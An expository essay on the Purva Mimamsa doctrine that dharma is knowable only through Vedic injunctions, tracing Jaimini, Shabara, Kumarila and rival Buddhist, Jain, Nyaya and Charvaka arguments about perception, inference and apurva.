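# The Mimamsa Claim That Dharma Is Knowable Only Through the Veda

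## The Mimamsa school, its opponents and the means of knowledge

Purva Mimamsa is a school of Indian philosophy that grew out of the study of Vedic ritual. Its followers, the Mimamsakas, hold that people can know dharma, roughly the conduct that leads to a person's good, only from the commands of the Veda, the oldest Sanskrit scriptures. In their view, neither the senses nor reasoning from what the senses show can reveal dharma, and no human teacher, however wise or holy, could have discovered it unaided. Mimamsakas defended this claim for about a thousand years, both against opponents who rejected the Veda and against others who revered it but disputed the Mimamsa account of its authority.

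### The Veda and its commands

The Veda is a large body of texts in several layers that teachers passed on orally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kumārila* dates the Veda's composition to between about 1200 BCE and the early first millennium CE, with some parts later still. Mimamsakas would reject any such date because they deny that anyone composed it. The older layers consist mainly of the Samhitas, collections of the mantras that priests recite, and the Brahmanas, prose texts about how and why to perform the sacrifices. Purva ("prior") Mimamsa studies these older layers. Its sister school, Uttara ("subsequent") Mimamsa, better known as Vedanta, studies the Upanishads, which are later and deal with the self and ultimate reality.

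Mimamsakas care most about the Veda's injunctions, the sentences that tell someone to do something. The stock example is "one who desires heaven should offer the agnihotra". The agnihotra is a modest rite in which an offering, usually of milk, is made into a fire at dusk and at dawn. Anyone can watch the rite, but not its result, since heaven, if it comes, comes after death. The injunction therefore connects a visible act with an invisible result, and most of the dispute is about how anyone could know that the connection holds.

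A school of interpreters arose because the Veda makes a poor ritual manual. Keith, in *Karma Mimansa* (1921), argues that priests could never have worked from the surviving texts alone. There must once have been a full oral tradition of how to carry out each sacrifice, and as it grew obscure, scholars tried to reconstruct the procedure from the texts by reasoning. Some problems were simple. If a Brahmana mentions cooking the rice before husking it, for example, the interpreters held that the priest should still husk it first. Harder problems arose where the order of the mantras conflicts with the order of actions in the Brahmanas. The interpreters followed the mantras, because priests recite them during the sacrifice itself. They also had to settle who performs an action when the text names no one, and how to carry out the many derivative sacrifices for which the texts give few details.

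The word *mimamsa*, "inquiry", already occurs in the Brahmanas for discussions of this kind. But Keith points out that the older ritualists chose between rival practices by the symbolic meaning of the act, and did not appeal to authority or try to reconcile authoritative texts, as the later school did. So the interpreters seem to have assumed the Veda's authority well before anyone wrote a philosophical defence of it.

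### Jaimini and his commentators

The school's founding text is the *Mimamsa Sutra*, a collection of aphorisms that tradition attributes to Jaimini, about whom historians know almost nothing. Its date is uncertain. LinguIndic's *Mīmāṃsā*, an online guide to Indian traditions of linguistic thought, dates it to about 50 CE. Keith thought it was no later than 200 CE and probably not much earlier, since the epic *Mahabharata* mentions Jaimini as an ancient sage but never as a philosopher.

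By one traditional count the work has 2,652 aphorisms in twelve books, which treat about 915 topics. Each topic is set out as a debate, with a subject, a doubt about it, a plausible first answer, and then the reply and conclusion. The opening aphorism says only that an inquiry into dharma comes next, so the commentators had to supply much of the argument. They took it to address a dispute over two Vedic precepts. One tells the student to study the Veda, and the other tells him to take a ceremonial bath after he has studied it. The bath ends his years with his teacher, and the dispute was over whether he may take it as soon as he has the text by heart. The commentators concluded that he may not, because learning the words is not yet study, and that he should stay on to inquire into dharma.

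Nearly all of this concerns ritual, and the claim about knowledge takes up only a few aphorisms at the start. Aphorism 1.1.2 defines dharma by reference to injunction (*codana*). Olivelle (2018), in *Purva Mimansha*, a note to a mailing list for Sanskritists, renders the sense as "something beneficial disclosed by a Vedic injunction". Aphorism 1.1.4 denies that perception can reveal dharma, and 1.1.5 makes the tie between words and their meanings primordial. A systematic theory of knowledge came only with the commentators. An early commentator of uncertain name, whom scholars call the Vrittikara ("author of the gloss"), added discussions of the validity and forms of knowledge, possibly under the influence of the rival Nyaya school. His work survives only in a long extract in Shabara's commentary, which dates from around 400 CE and is the oldest to survive complete. Later Mimamsakas present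 their own views as explanations of Shabara's.

Two of those later writers, Kumarila Bhatta and Prabhakara, divided the school. Kumarila flourished around 660 CE and Prabhakara around 700, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Kumarila, and Prabhakara was traditionally held to be Kumarila's pupil. Keith reversed the order, putting Prabhakara at about 600–650 and Kumarila no earlier than 700, partly because Kumarila criticises opinions that Prabhakara expresses, while Prabhakara does not recognisably reply to Kumarila. The order makes little difference to the argument about dharma, for which Kumarila is the main source either way. His *Shlokavarttika*, a verse commentary on the first part of Shabara's work, contains the fullest defence of the claim and is the text that opponents most often set out to refute.

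### The rivals

Kumarila's most persistent adversaries were Buddhists. Dignaga (about 480–540) gave Indian logic much of its technical vocabulary. Dharmakirti, a contemporary of Kumarila, revised Dignaga's system partly in answer to Kumarila's criticisms. In a Tibetan legend, Dharmakirti enters Kumarila's household in disguise to learn his doctrines and then beats him in debate. The story is doubtful as history, but it suggests how seriously Buddhists took Kumarila. A century later, Shantarakshita (about 725–788) quoted Kumarila at such length to refute him that scholars can recover large parts of one of Kumarila's lost works from the quotations.

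*Dissenting Yogis*, a study of the long dispute between Mimamsakas and Buddhists, describes the Buddhist claim that sufficiently refined meditation could yield spiritual insight with its own authority. If this were true, a person could reject the Veda on the basis of what he had perceived himself. Mimamsakas denied that such perception exists.

The Jains made a comparable claim that their founding teachers were omniscient. Kumarila attacked this doctrine as stated in the *Aptamimamsa* of the Jain philosopher Samantabhadra, and the later Jains Vidyananda and Prabhachandra attacked Kumarila in return.

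Nyaya, the school of logic, and Vaisheshika, a school of metaphysics that later merged with it, were opponents who accepted the Veda. Most Nyaya philosophers, though, took God to be its author and thought that it deserved belief because, as with any good testimony, the speaker knows the truth and means to tell it. Their leading writers included Vatsyayana in the fourth century, Uddyotakara in the sixth and Udayana in the eleventh. A Nyaya critic of Mimamsa could be as committed to the rites as any Mimamsaka. Jayanta Bhatta, also a leading Nyaya writer, came from a family well versed in Mimamsa. Keith relates that his grandfather became convinced that sacrifice works when he performed one and obtained a village by it, presumably as the gift of a king of Kashmir.

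The Charvakas were materialists who rejected the Veda, the afterlife and most of what the other schools called knowledge. Their main argument was that inference requires knowing that every case of one thing is a case of another, and that nobody has observed every case.

### Perception, inference and testimony

These schools could argue with one another because they shared the framework of *pramanas*, or means of knowledge, and each asked which ones there are. A means of knowledge is a source of true cognition, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology in Classical Indian Philosophy* stresses that most schools took "true" strictly. On this view, seeing a rope as a snake only resembles perception, and a lie is not testimony. Calling the Veda a means of knowledge is therefore a stronger claim than calling it generally dependable.

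A fire can illustrate the three main candidates. A woman standing beside it sees the flames and knows of it by perception. A man in the valley sees only smoke above the mountain and knows of the fire by inference, because he remembers that wherever there is smoke there is fire. A third person, who has seen neither smoke nor flames, knows of it by testimony, having heard about it from a herdsman who has just come down.

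Much of the later argument depends on this inference, which involves a place (the mountain), a sign (the smoke), the thing to be known (the fire) and an invariable connection between the last two. Dignaga laid down three tests for a good sign. The person must know that the sign is present in the place. He must know of at least one case in which the sign and the thing inferred occurred together, such as a kitchen hearth. And he must know of no case in which the sign occurred without the thing inferred. The second test is the one that matters for dharma, because the man in the valley can infer a fire he has never seen only if he or someone else has seen other fires.

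Testimony divided the schools more sharply. Nyaya defines it as the statement of an *apta*, a trustworthy person who knows the truth and wants to communicate it without deceit. Vatsyayana added that even a foreigner could qualify. Buddhists and Vaisheshikas did not count testimony as a separate means of knowledge. On their analysis, the third person in the example infers that there is a fire from the herdsman's reliability and his statement that there is one. Mimamsakas could not accept this because a text without an author has no speaker whose reliability could serve as a premise. They held that words can give knowledge directly, whether or not they come from a speaker.

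Three further candidates appear mainly in Mimamsa and in the schools close to it. Analogy gives knowledge of a likeness, as when someone meets a wild ox and recognises its similarity to the cow at home. (Nyaya accepts analogy too, but only as a way of learning what a word refers to.) Presumption supplies whatever must be so if the known facts are to make sense: Devadatta is fat and never eats by day, so he must eat at night. Non-perception gives knowledge of absences, such as that there is no jar on the floor. The schools accepted the following:

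| School | Means of knowledge |
|---|---|
| Charvaka | perception |
| Buddhists (Dignaga and Dharmakirti) | perception, inference |
| Vaisheshika | perception, inference |
| Jains | perception, inference, testimony |
| Nyaya | perception, inference, analogy, testimony |
| Mimamsa (followers of Prabhakara) | perception, inference, analogy, presumption, testimony |
| Mimamsa (followers of Kumarila) | the same five, and non-perception |

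Mimamsakas thus accepted more means of knowledge than any of these rivals did, but still held that only one of them gives knowledge of dharma. They had no general distrust of the senses or reasoning. Kumarila was a firm realist about ordinary objects, and he thought people were entitled to believe what they see unless something counts against it.

### The argument in outline

No single passage in Jaimini sets out the whole argument. Put together from his aphorisms and the commentators, it runs as follows.

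1. Dharma is not an existing thing that the senses could meet. It is something that people have still to bring about by acting.
2. Perception reaches only what is present to the senses. Aphorism 1.1.4 rests on this point.
3. Inference depends on earlier perception, and so it cannot go where perception has never been. Jaimini mentions only perception. Keith credits the Vrittikara with extending the point to inference, analogy, presumption and non-perception.
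4. No person has special access to dharma, whether through meditation, omniscience or any other gift.
5. The Veda has no author, so no author's ignorance or dishonesty could have spoiled it.
6. A cognition stands unless something refutes it. The agnihotra sentence gives anyone who understands it a definite thought, and nobody is in a position to show that the thought is false.

Therefore the injunctions of the Veda give knowledge of dharma, and nothing else does.

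Premises 1 to 4 rule out the other routes to knowing dharma. A Charvaka could grant all four and conclude that there is no dharma to know, so Mimamsakas also need premises 5 and 6, which support the Veda itself. Medhatithi, a commentator on the law book of Manu, states both in *Manusmriti with the Commentary of Medhatithi*, saying that the Veda produces cognitions that nothing ever overturns and that it is no person's work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Kumarila points out that the two are logically independent. Premise 6 would give a Mimamsaka little support without premise 5, because a Buddhist who listens to a sermon of the Buddha and knows of nothing against it could claim the same entitlement to believe it. Mimamsakas answer that the Buddha was a person, and people make mistakes and tell lies.

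Buddhists and Jains had the strongest motive to attack premise 4, since each community believed its teaching came from someone who had seen the truth for himself. Nyaya philosophers aimed much of their criticism at premises 5 and 6. They thought that a sentence needs a speaker, and that knowing a cognition is true requires evidence beyond the cognition itself.

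## What "dharma" covers in the claim

Jaimini defines dharma in three Sanskrit words, *codana-lakshano 'rtho dharmah*, "dharma is a good that injunction indicates." On one reading, this makes the Mimamsa claim true by definition, and a Buddhist would have nothing to dispute.

### The definition in aphorism 1.1.2

The compound *codana-lakshana* means "indicated by injunction". A *lakshana* is a mark by which someone recognises a thing, so the compound concerns how people come to know dharma. *Artha* can mean a thing, a purpose or a good, and Shabara takes it as a good. *A History of Indian Philosophy Volume 4* (Dasgupta, 1949) quotes the Sanskrit passage in which Shabara explains that an *artha* is what leads to the highest good, as the jyotishtoma (a soma sacrifice) does, and that its opposite leads to harm. He therefore excludes rites such as the Shyena, which a man performs to kill an enemy,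 from dharma.

Shabara explains the word *dharma* by appealing to usage. People call a man who performs sacrifices *dharmika*, "righteous". Since they name a man after what he does, as they call someone who reaps a reaper, Shabara concludes that sacrifice must be dharma. More generally, he says, dharma is whatever joins a person to the highest good.

This general description gives the claim its content. Suppose that "dharma" simply meant "whatever the Veda enjoins". A Buddhist could then agree that only the Veda reveals dharma, and go back to his meditation. Dasgupta comes close to this reading when he writes that dharma by definition includes only results that people gain by following Vedic injunctions. But Shabara's description does not mention the Veda, and Buddhists and Jains also believed that some acts lead to the highest good. What they disputed was that these are the acts the Veda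 enjoins, and that nobody could have identified them in any other way. (The appeal to usage would not have moved them, since a Buddhist had no reason to call a man righteous for sacrificing.)

### Why dharma is always yet to be

Mimamsakas typically describe dharma as "yet to be" (*bhavishyat*). One reason is that many rites have results that come only after death. Another is that a command such as "should offer" concerns an offering that nobody has made yet. Even a man who has made the agnihotra at dusk has to make it again at dawn. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Kumarila, drawing on the scholar Francis Clooney, describes a ritual world that people must continually renew and never finish making. Mimamsakas also had a maxim that what exists serves what is still to be brought about. In an injunction, the nouns stand for things that already exist, such as the milk and the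 fire, and the verb stands for what the sacrificer must still bring about.

In verses of the *Shlokavarttika* that Dasgupta quotes, Kumarila holds that substances, actions and qualities can themselves be dharma, though not in the form in which the senses perceive them. They are dharma insofar as they are means to a good, and people can learn that they are such means only from the Veda. A man watching an agnihotra can therefore see the milk, the fire and the priest's movements without seeing that they are dharma, because he cannot perceive the relation between the act and its result.

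Kataoka's *The Evolution of Bhāvanā and Niyoga* describes a group of Mimamsakas who held that dharma is eternal, rather than yet to come into being, and that a rite only makes it manifest. The grammarian Bhartrihari, reporting such a view, compares dharma to a master whose servants, by serving him, move him to reward them. A Sanskrit report quoted in *Studies On Bhartrhari* distinguishes older Mimamsakas, who used "dharma" for something that rites produce, from Shabara's followers, who used it for the rites themselves.

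The theory that dharma is eternal makes it hard to explain why a sacrifice should send the sacrificer to heaven and not his neighbour. On this theory, the sacrifice reveals a dharma that belongs to nobody in particular, much as a lamp reveals a pot to everyone in the room. Later defenders replied that what becomes manifest varies with whatever manifests it, so each sacrificer gets the result of his own rite.

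### Four accounts of what dharma is

Mimamsakas debated the nature of dharma largely through the grammar of one sentence, "one who desires heaven should sacrifice". Kataoka traces their disagreement back to Jaimini and Badari, another early teacher. Badari took the verb literally. On his reading, the sacrifice is the thing to accomplish, and the words "who desires heaven" only identify who should perform it. That person will reach heaven, but this happens automatically.

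Jaimini thought that this made the command incoherent, since it would tell a man who wants heaven to produce something else. People exert themselves for pleasure, so the command must mean that he should produce heaven by means of a sacrifice. Shabara compares it to the advice that "someone who wants to collect firewood should go to the forest", which implies that going to the forest is a way to get firewood. The comparison is imperfect, as Shabara's own wording shows, because people know about forests and firewood from experience.

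The plain sense of the verb makes the sacrifice the thing to be done. Jaimini had to depart from that sense, while Badari kept it but was left without any Vedic statement that sacrifice produces heaven. Badari's side argued that sacrifice must have a pleasant result, since otherwise the Veda's command would be pointless. Shabara replied that water is useless to a man who wants to burn something, but that this does not give water the power to burn.

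Shabara and Kumarila developed Jaimini's reading. They held that the verb in an injunction expresses both a particular act and a general activity of "bringing into being" (*bhavana*). Three things must then be specified: the result the sacrificer is to bring about, which is heaven; the means, which is the sacrifice; and the manner, which the ritual texts lay down. Shabara and Kumarila understood dharma as the enjoined act as a means to a good.

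Prabhakara, whom Kataoka regards as Badari's heir, made the command central. For him, the hearer should carry out a command, or duty (*niyoga*), that has the sacrifice as its object, and "heaven" again only describes the hearer. Dasgupta reports that dharma for Prabhakara is apurva, which a rite produces and which lasts unseen until the result arrives. The two reports are compatible because, as Kataoka explains, *niyoga* took over the role of the lasting link between rite and result.

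Mandana Mishra, who wrote a treatise on injunctions called the *Vidhiviveka*, went furthest in the opposite direction. He held that the verb ending that English renders as "should" conveys that the act is a means to something the hearer desires. On this view, an injunction is fundamentally information about means and ends. Kataoka uses terms from modern ethics to contrast the two approaches, calling Prabhakara's deontological, because duty is binding in itself, and Mandana's utilitarian, because the act matters for its result.

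The choice between them affects how strong the Mimamsa claim can be. If dharma is a duty, as Prabhakara thought, a Mimamsaka can argue that perception and inference cannot in principle reveal it, since they show what is the case and a duty is something a person has yet to fulfil. Mandana cannot argue this way, because he treats the link between sacrifice and heaven as a causal fact, and people often infer causal facts, as when they see smoke and infer fire. He has to argue instead that nobody can observe heaven following a sacrifice. Kumarila is in much the same position, since he says that the senses cannot detect that an act is a means to a good.

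The Vaisheshikas understood dharma quite differently. Prashastapada, in the classic statement of their system (translated in Jha 1915, *Padarthadharmasamgraha and Nyayakandali*), makes dharma a quality of the self, as pleasure is. It arises when a person performs the prescribed acts with pure intentions and without seeking visible gain. It brings happiness and finally liberation, and it ends once the person has enjoyed all the happiness due from it, which may take thousands of years.

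Shridhara, a tenth-century commentator on Prashastapada, defends this view by elimination. A sacrifice is soon over, so it cannot directly cause a heaven that comes much later. Something must last in between, and it must reside somewhere. It cannot reside in the act, which has gone, or in heaven, which the sacrificer has not yet reached. If it resided in some eternal substance such as ether, it would do the sacrificer no good. It must therefore reside in his self. Shridhara adds that people who call the sacrifice "dharma" are speaking figuratively, just as they call sandalwood paste "heaven" because it gives them pleasure.

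### Apurva

Mimamsakas knew the problem of the delayed result well before Shridhara used it against them. Shabara's predecessor the Vrittikara discusses it in connection with the Chitra, a sacrifice for a man who wants cattle. An opponent objects that no cattle appear when the rite ends. He argues that a sacrifice should give its result while it is going on, just as a massage gives pleasure only while it lasts. The Chitra gave nothing during its performance, and it no longer exists by the time the man gets his cattle. The opponent adds that when the cattle come, people can see some other cause for them.

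Kumarila answers by presumption, the reasoning by which we conclude that Devadatta, who is fat but does not eat by day, must eat at night. The Veda declares that the sacrifice brings about heaven. Since heaven comes only later, this can be true only if the sacrifice leaves behind something that lasts. Kumarila calls this apurva, literally "not there before", and argues for it at length in his *Tantravarttika*, the continuation of his commentary on Shabara.

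Nyaya writers reasoned in a similar way. Their founding aphorisms compare the delayed result to the fruit of a tree watered long before it bears, and Vatsyayana took a residual force to link the act to its result. They disagreed with Mimamsa mostly about where such a force could reside. Kumarila held that one thing's potency can be present in another, wherever its effects show it to be, so a sacrifice's potency could be present in the sacrificer's self. Shridhara denied that this was possible. Kataoka suggests that Shabara deliberately avoided saying that apurva resides in the soul.

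The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry says it is hard not to regard apurva as ad hoc, though it allows that the idea looks more reasonable to someone who already accepts a duty to perform the rites. That seems right, because the argument starts from the Vedic statement that sacrifice brings about heaven. Someone who doubts that statement has seen a rite end and nothing happen, and needs no hidden link to explain it. So apurva can answer the objection that the Veda's promise is impossible, but it gives no independent reason to believe the promise.

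Kumarila thinks the Vedic sentence assigns a result to the sacrifice, and he uses presumption only to explain how that result can come late. His argument differs from the one Shabara rejected with his example of the water, where Badari's side used presumption to give the sacrifice a result that, on their own reading, no Vedic sentence assigned to it.

### Visible and invisible purposes

Mimamsakas thought that people could find out some of what is worth doing without the Veda. Their test was whether ordinary experience shows what an act is good for. The question comes up in aphorisms 1.3.1 and 1.3.2, on smriti, the authored traditional texts. *32 Introduction*, a chapter on custom as a source of dharma, lists some of the rules under discussion: making certain offerings to the ancestors, digging a tank or setting up a stand with free water for travellers, and leaving tufts of hair on a boy's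 head when it is first shaved. Jaimini accepts such rules as authoritative because the people who keep them also follow the Veda.

Shabara, in a comment quoted by Dasgupta, says that some customary practices have authority simply because their purpose is visible. Tanks and water-stands, for example, are for the benefit of others and "not for dharma". By the same test, a rule to obey one's teacher needs no Vedic support, since a pupil soon notices that a contented teacher explains more. Prashastapada, by contrast, lists attendance on the teacher among a student's means of acquiring dharma. Shabara is not entirely strict about the distinction, since he also cites a Vedic verse as a hint of the rule about water-stands, although their visible purpose should have been enough.

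The distinction also applies within the sacrifice. Keith explains that purifying the materials, for example by sprinkling the corn with water, serves the sacrifice and has no apurva of its own. When the sacrificer drinks milk at the jyotishtoma, the act has an apurva even though it also has a visible result. An offering to the deity Tanunapat has no obvious effect on the substance or on the person who offers it, so the interpreters had to assume an apurva.

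Rites for rain are harder to place. Shridhara mentions the Kariri, which a man performs when he wants rain and which benefits everyone where the rain falls. People can see both the rite and the rain, so if a visible result were enough to put an act outside dharma, the Kariri would be excluded along with digging tanks. But while anyone can understand how digging a tank provides water, nobody can see how an offering brings rain, or would have thought of trying it. The connection between act and result must therefore be what is invisible, as Kumarila's verses imply. This keeps the Kariri within dharma, at some risk to the Veda's defenders, because people can check whether rain follows and a sceptic can attribute any rain to the season. Rites that promise heaven are less exposed to both objections.

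Several smriti texts count truthfulness as dharma for everyone, and so does Prashastapada, along with harmlessness and benevolence. A Mimamsaka could recommend truthfulness for its usefulness alone, since people who lie to one another can hardly trade or live together. Counting it as dharma widens the content of dharma but does not give it a new source. Shridhara asks how anyone could learn the means to something the senses cannot reach, and answers that the Veda and the law books lay them down. He even distinguishes a visible and an invisible side of harmlessness. Merely refraining from harm only prevents demerit, but a resolve never to harm any living being earns merit, because scripture prescribes it.

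Kindness is in the same category as the water-stand. The lawgiver Brihaspati counts it as dharma and describes it as a felt duty to rescue friend or foe from trouble, and the rescue can be seen. The Mimamsa claim does not discourage kindness or deny that a person can know his help did good. He goes beyond what he can know only if he concludes, without support from a Vedic text, that his kindness will also bring him some unseen good.

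### Dharma and morality

The law books recognized more ways of knowing dharma. The St Andrews Encyclopaedia of Theology lists their four "roots" of dharma as revelation, tradition, conduct and personal satisfaction, and the last looks like an appeal to conscience. Medhatithi, commenting on Manu, rejected that reading and accepted only the satisfaction of people whose habits the Veda had already formed. Where Manu speaks of the "character" of those who know the Veda, Medhatithi took the word to mean their concentration in keeping the Veda's meaning in mind. A later commentator, Kulluka, took the same word to mean a set of virtues including gentleness, gratitude and mercy.

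Dasgupta is the clearest example of a scholar who limits the Mimamsa claim to ritual. He finds that dharma in this sense has almost nothing to do with ordinary morality, apart from a "little germ" of non-injury in the exclusion of rites that harm others. He calls it "a relief" that some later smritis extended dharma to the virtues. He is right about most of the content, but the Veda also has some rules that govern conduct outside the sacrifice. *32 Introduction* reports that Kumarila's examples include a rule against assaulting a brahmin. Dharma therefore overlaps slightly with what modern readers call morality, and it conflicts outright with the morality of anyone who thinks it wrong to kill an animal in a sacrifice.

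Other scholars think the claim covers more than ritual technique. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher J. N. Mohanty sees in it an ethics based on founding texts, which each generation is free to reinterpret. *The Introductory Lecture* treats Jaimini's definition as a definition of law, with apurva as the sanction, and adds that belief in the reward does not matter. Clooney stays closer to the sacrifice, arguing that Mimamsakas ultimately care more about what serves the rite than what serves the person performing it. *Dharma and the Enjoined Subject* (2018) reads Jaimini's dharma as a philosophy of Vedic practice that can inform the modern study of ritual.

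Reading the claim as one about moral knowledge suits Prabhakara best, since he holds that an injunction conveys obligation itself. It suits Kumarila and Mandana less well, because they hold that the Veda teaches which acts bring which benefits. Shabara cannot have meant the claim to cover all of morality, given what he says about tanks.

In practice the doctrine covered more than the definition did. Kumarila argued that smriti is authoritative insofar as it is rooted in the Veda, even where no one can now identify the Vedic text. Sheldon Pollock, a historian of Sanskrit culture, holds that this reasoning let whole fields of brahmin learning claim the same timeless authority and so made a particular social order look natural, a criticism discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry. The wider lists of duties that Dasgupta preferred are open to the same criticism. Prashastapada's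 list begins with faith, harmlessness, benevolence and truthfulness for everyone, but it also requires shudras, the lowest of the four castes, to submit to the other three.

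## Why perception and inference are said to fail

If dharma is whatever joins a person to the highest good, Mimamsakas still have to show that only injunction can reveal it. Jaimini addresses this in one aphorism, 1.1.4, which deals only with perception. Kumarila supplied most of the remaining argument in his commentary on that aphorism, the perception chapter of the *Shlokavarttika*.

### Aphorism 1.1.4

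Jaimini describes perception as the cognition that arises when a person's senses connect with an existing thing. He says perception is "not a condition", because it grasps only what is present, but he does not say what it is not a condition for. *Sense perception cannot grasp dharma* (2011) explains that he means to exclude perception as a way of knowing dharma, which he had defined two aphorisms earlier.

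Jaimini's description of perception is too broad to serve as a definition. A man who mistakes mother-of-pearl for silver has a cognition that arose when his eyes met an existing thing, but most schools did not count mistakes as perception. The Vrittikara proposed swapping the words *sat* ("existing") and *tat* ("that"), so that perception would be cognition of the same thing with which the senses connect. This excludes the silver. Jayanta, in a passage that *I See What I Should Do* translates, objects that the new wording still counts some doubts as perception. Someone who cannot tell whether he is looking at a post or a person is in visual contact with one of the two things he has in mind. As Dixit (1983) explains in *Slokavartika a Study*, Kumarila avoided the problem by denying that Jaimini meant to define perception. He needs only a feature that all perception has, even if some errors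 have it too.

Kumarila reads the aphorism as a chain of reasons. Perception cannot reveal dharma because it grasps only what is present. It is limited in this way because it arises from contact between the senses and something present. It arises from such contact because it is perception, and perception works this way for everyone. A believer in yogic perception would reject the last step, and Kumarila meant the aphorism to rule out such perception too.

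The word "present" covers two grounds, which Keith separates. Dharma does not exist until someone acts, and it is not the kind of thing that could touch a sense organ. The first ground is weak on its own. Anyone can see tomorrow's sunrise by waiting, and when a man performs the agnihotra at dusk, his neighbours can watch an act that did not yet exist that morning. Jayanta dismisses all the talk of time as a technicality. He says people know that moving can take someone from one place to another, so he finds nothing outrageous in the idea that a sage could know the agnihotra can take someone to heaven.

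The point about contact answers him better. People learn that walking takes someone to a place by seeing a walker set out and later arrive. They see the sacrificer pour the milk, but they never see him arrive in heaven. *Agama Pramanyam*, a work by the Vaishnava theologian Yamuna, contains the same argument about consecration and the worship of God. No one can tell by the senses alone that these acts are means to the highest good. The same is true of Vedic rites and any others with an unseen reward.

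### Inference without a first case

In verse 22 of the chapter, Kumarila explains why Jaimini does not mention inference. He argues that all the other means of knowledge except testimony depend on perception, so ruling out perception rules them out too.

He gives the argument in verses 96 to 99. A person learns the invariable connection between a sign and the thing inferred from it by repeatedly observing the two together. Nobody observes dharma, so nobody can have observed it together with anything else or know that any sign is a sign of it.

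An opponent might reply that people could infer the connection instead of observing it. Kumarila answers that this second inference would need its own sign, thing inferred and connection. Suppose a man says that fire offerings must lead to heaven because whatever wise people do for the sake of heaven leads there. He now needs a case in which a wise person's act did lead to heaven, which is no easier to find. A third inference to support the second would have the same problem. Either the inferences go on without end or they stop at something that somebody observed, and in the case of dharma there is no such observation.

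The Charvakas raised the difficulty of establishing a connection against all inference, not just inference about dharma. *The Buddhist Philosophy of Universal Flux* points out that even if someone could observe every case of smoke, he would have nothing left to infer. Inference cannot establish the connection either, because every inference presupposes such a connection. Kumarila cannot accept this objection, since he relies on inference in ordinary matters.

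Kumarila therefore needs a standard that smoke can meet and dharma cannot. He comes closest to stating one in his chapter on presumption. An opponent there objects that nobody can say one thing never occurs without another until he has seen every case. Kumarila replies that he claims only that nobody has found the one without the other. Dixit considers this position correct and thinks Kumarila was the only Indian logician to hint at it, though only once and vaguely. The standard does separate smoke from dharma. People have seen a great many smoky kitchens with a fire in them and none without, but they have seen no cases at all involving dharma. A reader who accepts learning from experience can therefore still accept Kumarila's argument.

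In verses 87 to 94 an opponent disputes that inference depends on perception. He draws on Dignaga, who held that perception is free of all concepts. If so, the man in the valley cannot know through perception that what he sees is smoke, and his inference must begin from something other than perception. Kumarila answers by defining perception more broadly. First comes a bare awareness of the object, like that of an infant, and then a recognition of it as, say, a cow. He counts both as perception as long as the senses remain in contact with the object.

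The opponent's sharper objection is that a student has to hear the Veda to learn from it, and hearing is perception. If dependence on perception disqualifies inference, it should disqualify the Veda too. According to Dixit, Kumarila replies that there could be no inference without perception, but he does not elaborate at this point. This reply is not enough, because there could be no Vedic instruction without hearing either.

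A Mimamsaka could add that inference and testimony depend on perception in different ways. In an inference, perception supplies the connection, so the conclusion can only extend to a new case a connection that people have already observed. In testimony, perception supplies only the words, and a listener who knows their meanings can understand them in a new combination. A boy who has never left his village can understand the sentence "there is a city in the north whose king is blind", although he has never seen a city, a king and blindness together. He can understand it without knowing whether it is true. So this reply explains how an injunction can bring dharma to someone's mind, but it gives him no reason to believe the injunction.

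### The agnihotra as an attempted inference

Someone who wanted to infer that the agnihotra leads to heaven would have to reason as we do when we see smoke on a mountain and infer fire. The rite corresponds to the mountain, and leading to heaven corresponds to the fire. He would then need a sign that corresponds to the smoke.

Someone trying to infer that a ritual leads to heaven might take as his sign that it is an offering made into fire. Dignaga's first test requires him to know that the sign is present in this case, and he does, because he can see the priest make the offering. The second requires a known case in which an offering into fire led to heaven. He has none, whereas someone inferring fire from smoke can cite a kitchen hearth, where the two have been seen together. The third requires that he know of no offering into fire that failed to lead to heaven. He passes only because he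 can't find out where any sacrificer has gone, and he would pass for the same reason if he were trying to infer that the offering leads to hell.

Using another visible feature of the rite as the sign, such as the milk or the time of day, would make no difference. (Some opponents proposed the benefit or pain that an act causes as a sign of dharma.) Someone trying to infer dharma might therefore use "is enjoined by the Veda" as the sign. This could work if he already knew that what the Veda enjoins leads to good. But then he has learned about dharma from the Veda, and the inference only restates what he learned.

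A more promising sign that an act has a result is that sensible people spend effort and money on it. Farmers plough and get crops, and merchants load ships and make profits. Sensible people also go to great trouble over sacrifices, so sacrifices presumably have some result too. This inference has the form that Dignaga requires and does not use the Veda, but it does not identify the result. The sacrificer may gain heaven, cattle, or only the good opinion of his neighbours.

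Kumarila makes a related point in verse 98. He says that inference does not show what a thing is, so if people knew dharma by inference alone, the thing they inferred would have no definite character. The man in the valley can conclude that there is fire on the mountain because he has seen fire before and knows that it is hot and burns wood. If he had never seen fire, he could conclude at most that something on the mountain was making smoke, and he would not know whether it was dangerous or useful.

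Shabara takes the connection between rite and result directly from the injunction, so he does not need an earlier case to support an inference. *Philosophy and Vedic Exegesis in the Mimamsa* quotes him asking how anyone who understands from an injunction that the agnihotra results in heaven can say that it does not.

### Analogy, presumption and non-perception

Kumarila rejects analogy as a way of knowing dharma in a single verse. To recognise a wild ox's likeness to the cow at home, a person must have seen both animals. Someone might notice that a new rite closely resembles the agnihotra, with similar offerings at a similar hour, but he observes a likeness only between the visible parts of the two rites. To learn by analogy that the new rite has the same result, he would also have to observe a likeness between their results.

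Kumarila had more trouble with presumption, because it is used to establish things that nobody has observed. He had to answer the argument that some people are born rich and others poor before they have done anything to deserve either, so something unseen must account for the difference. On this view, it is the merit and demerit carried over from earlier acts. If so, anyone who sees rich and poor people can know that dharma exists.

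One possible explanation of the inequality between rich and poor is that people differ by nature. But the same man can be poor at one time and rich at another, although his nature would presumably stay the same, so Kumarila relies on a different reply. He allows that the inequality may show that some unseen cause exists, but says that it does not show which acts produce which results. For all anyone can tell by looking at the rich and the poor, pain might come from sacrifice and pleasure from slaughter. Nor could anyone tell which act brings heaven and which brings children. People do not act just because they know that something has made them unequal. They need to know that a certain act leads to a certain result, and Kumarila says they can learn this only from the Veda.

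In verse 109, Kumarila rejects the proposal that presumption shows that there is an unseen cause and the Veda supplies the details. Someone who has learned from the Veda that the agnihotra leads to heaven already knows that some acts have unseen results, so presumption adds nothing. In the next verse, he similarly rejects recasting the argument as an inference from effects in general to causes in general, because if scripture has to supply the details, it is the real means of knowledge.

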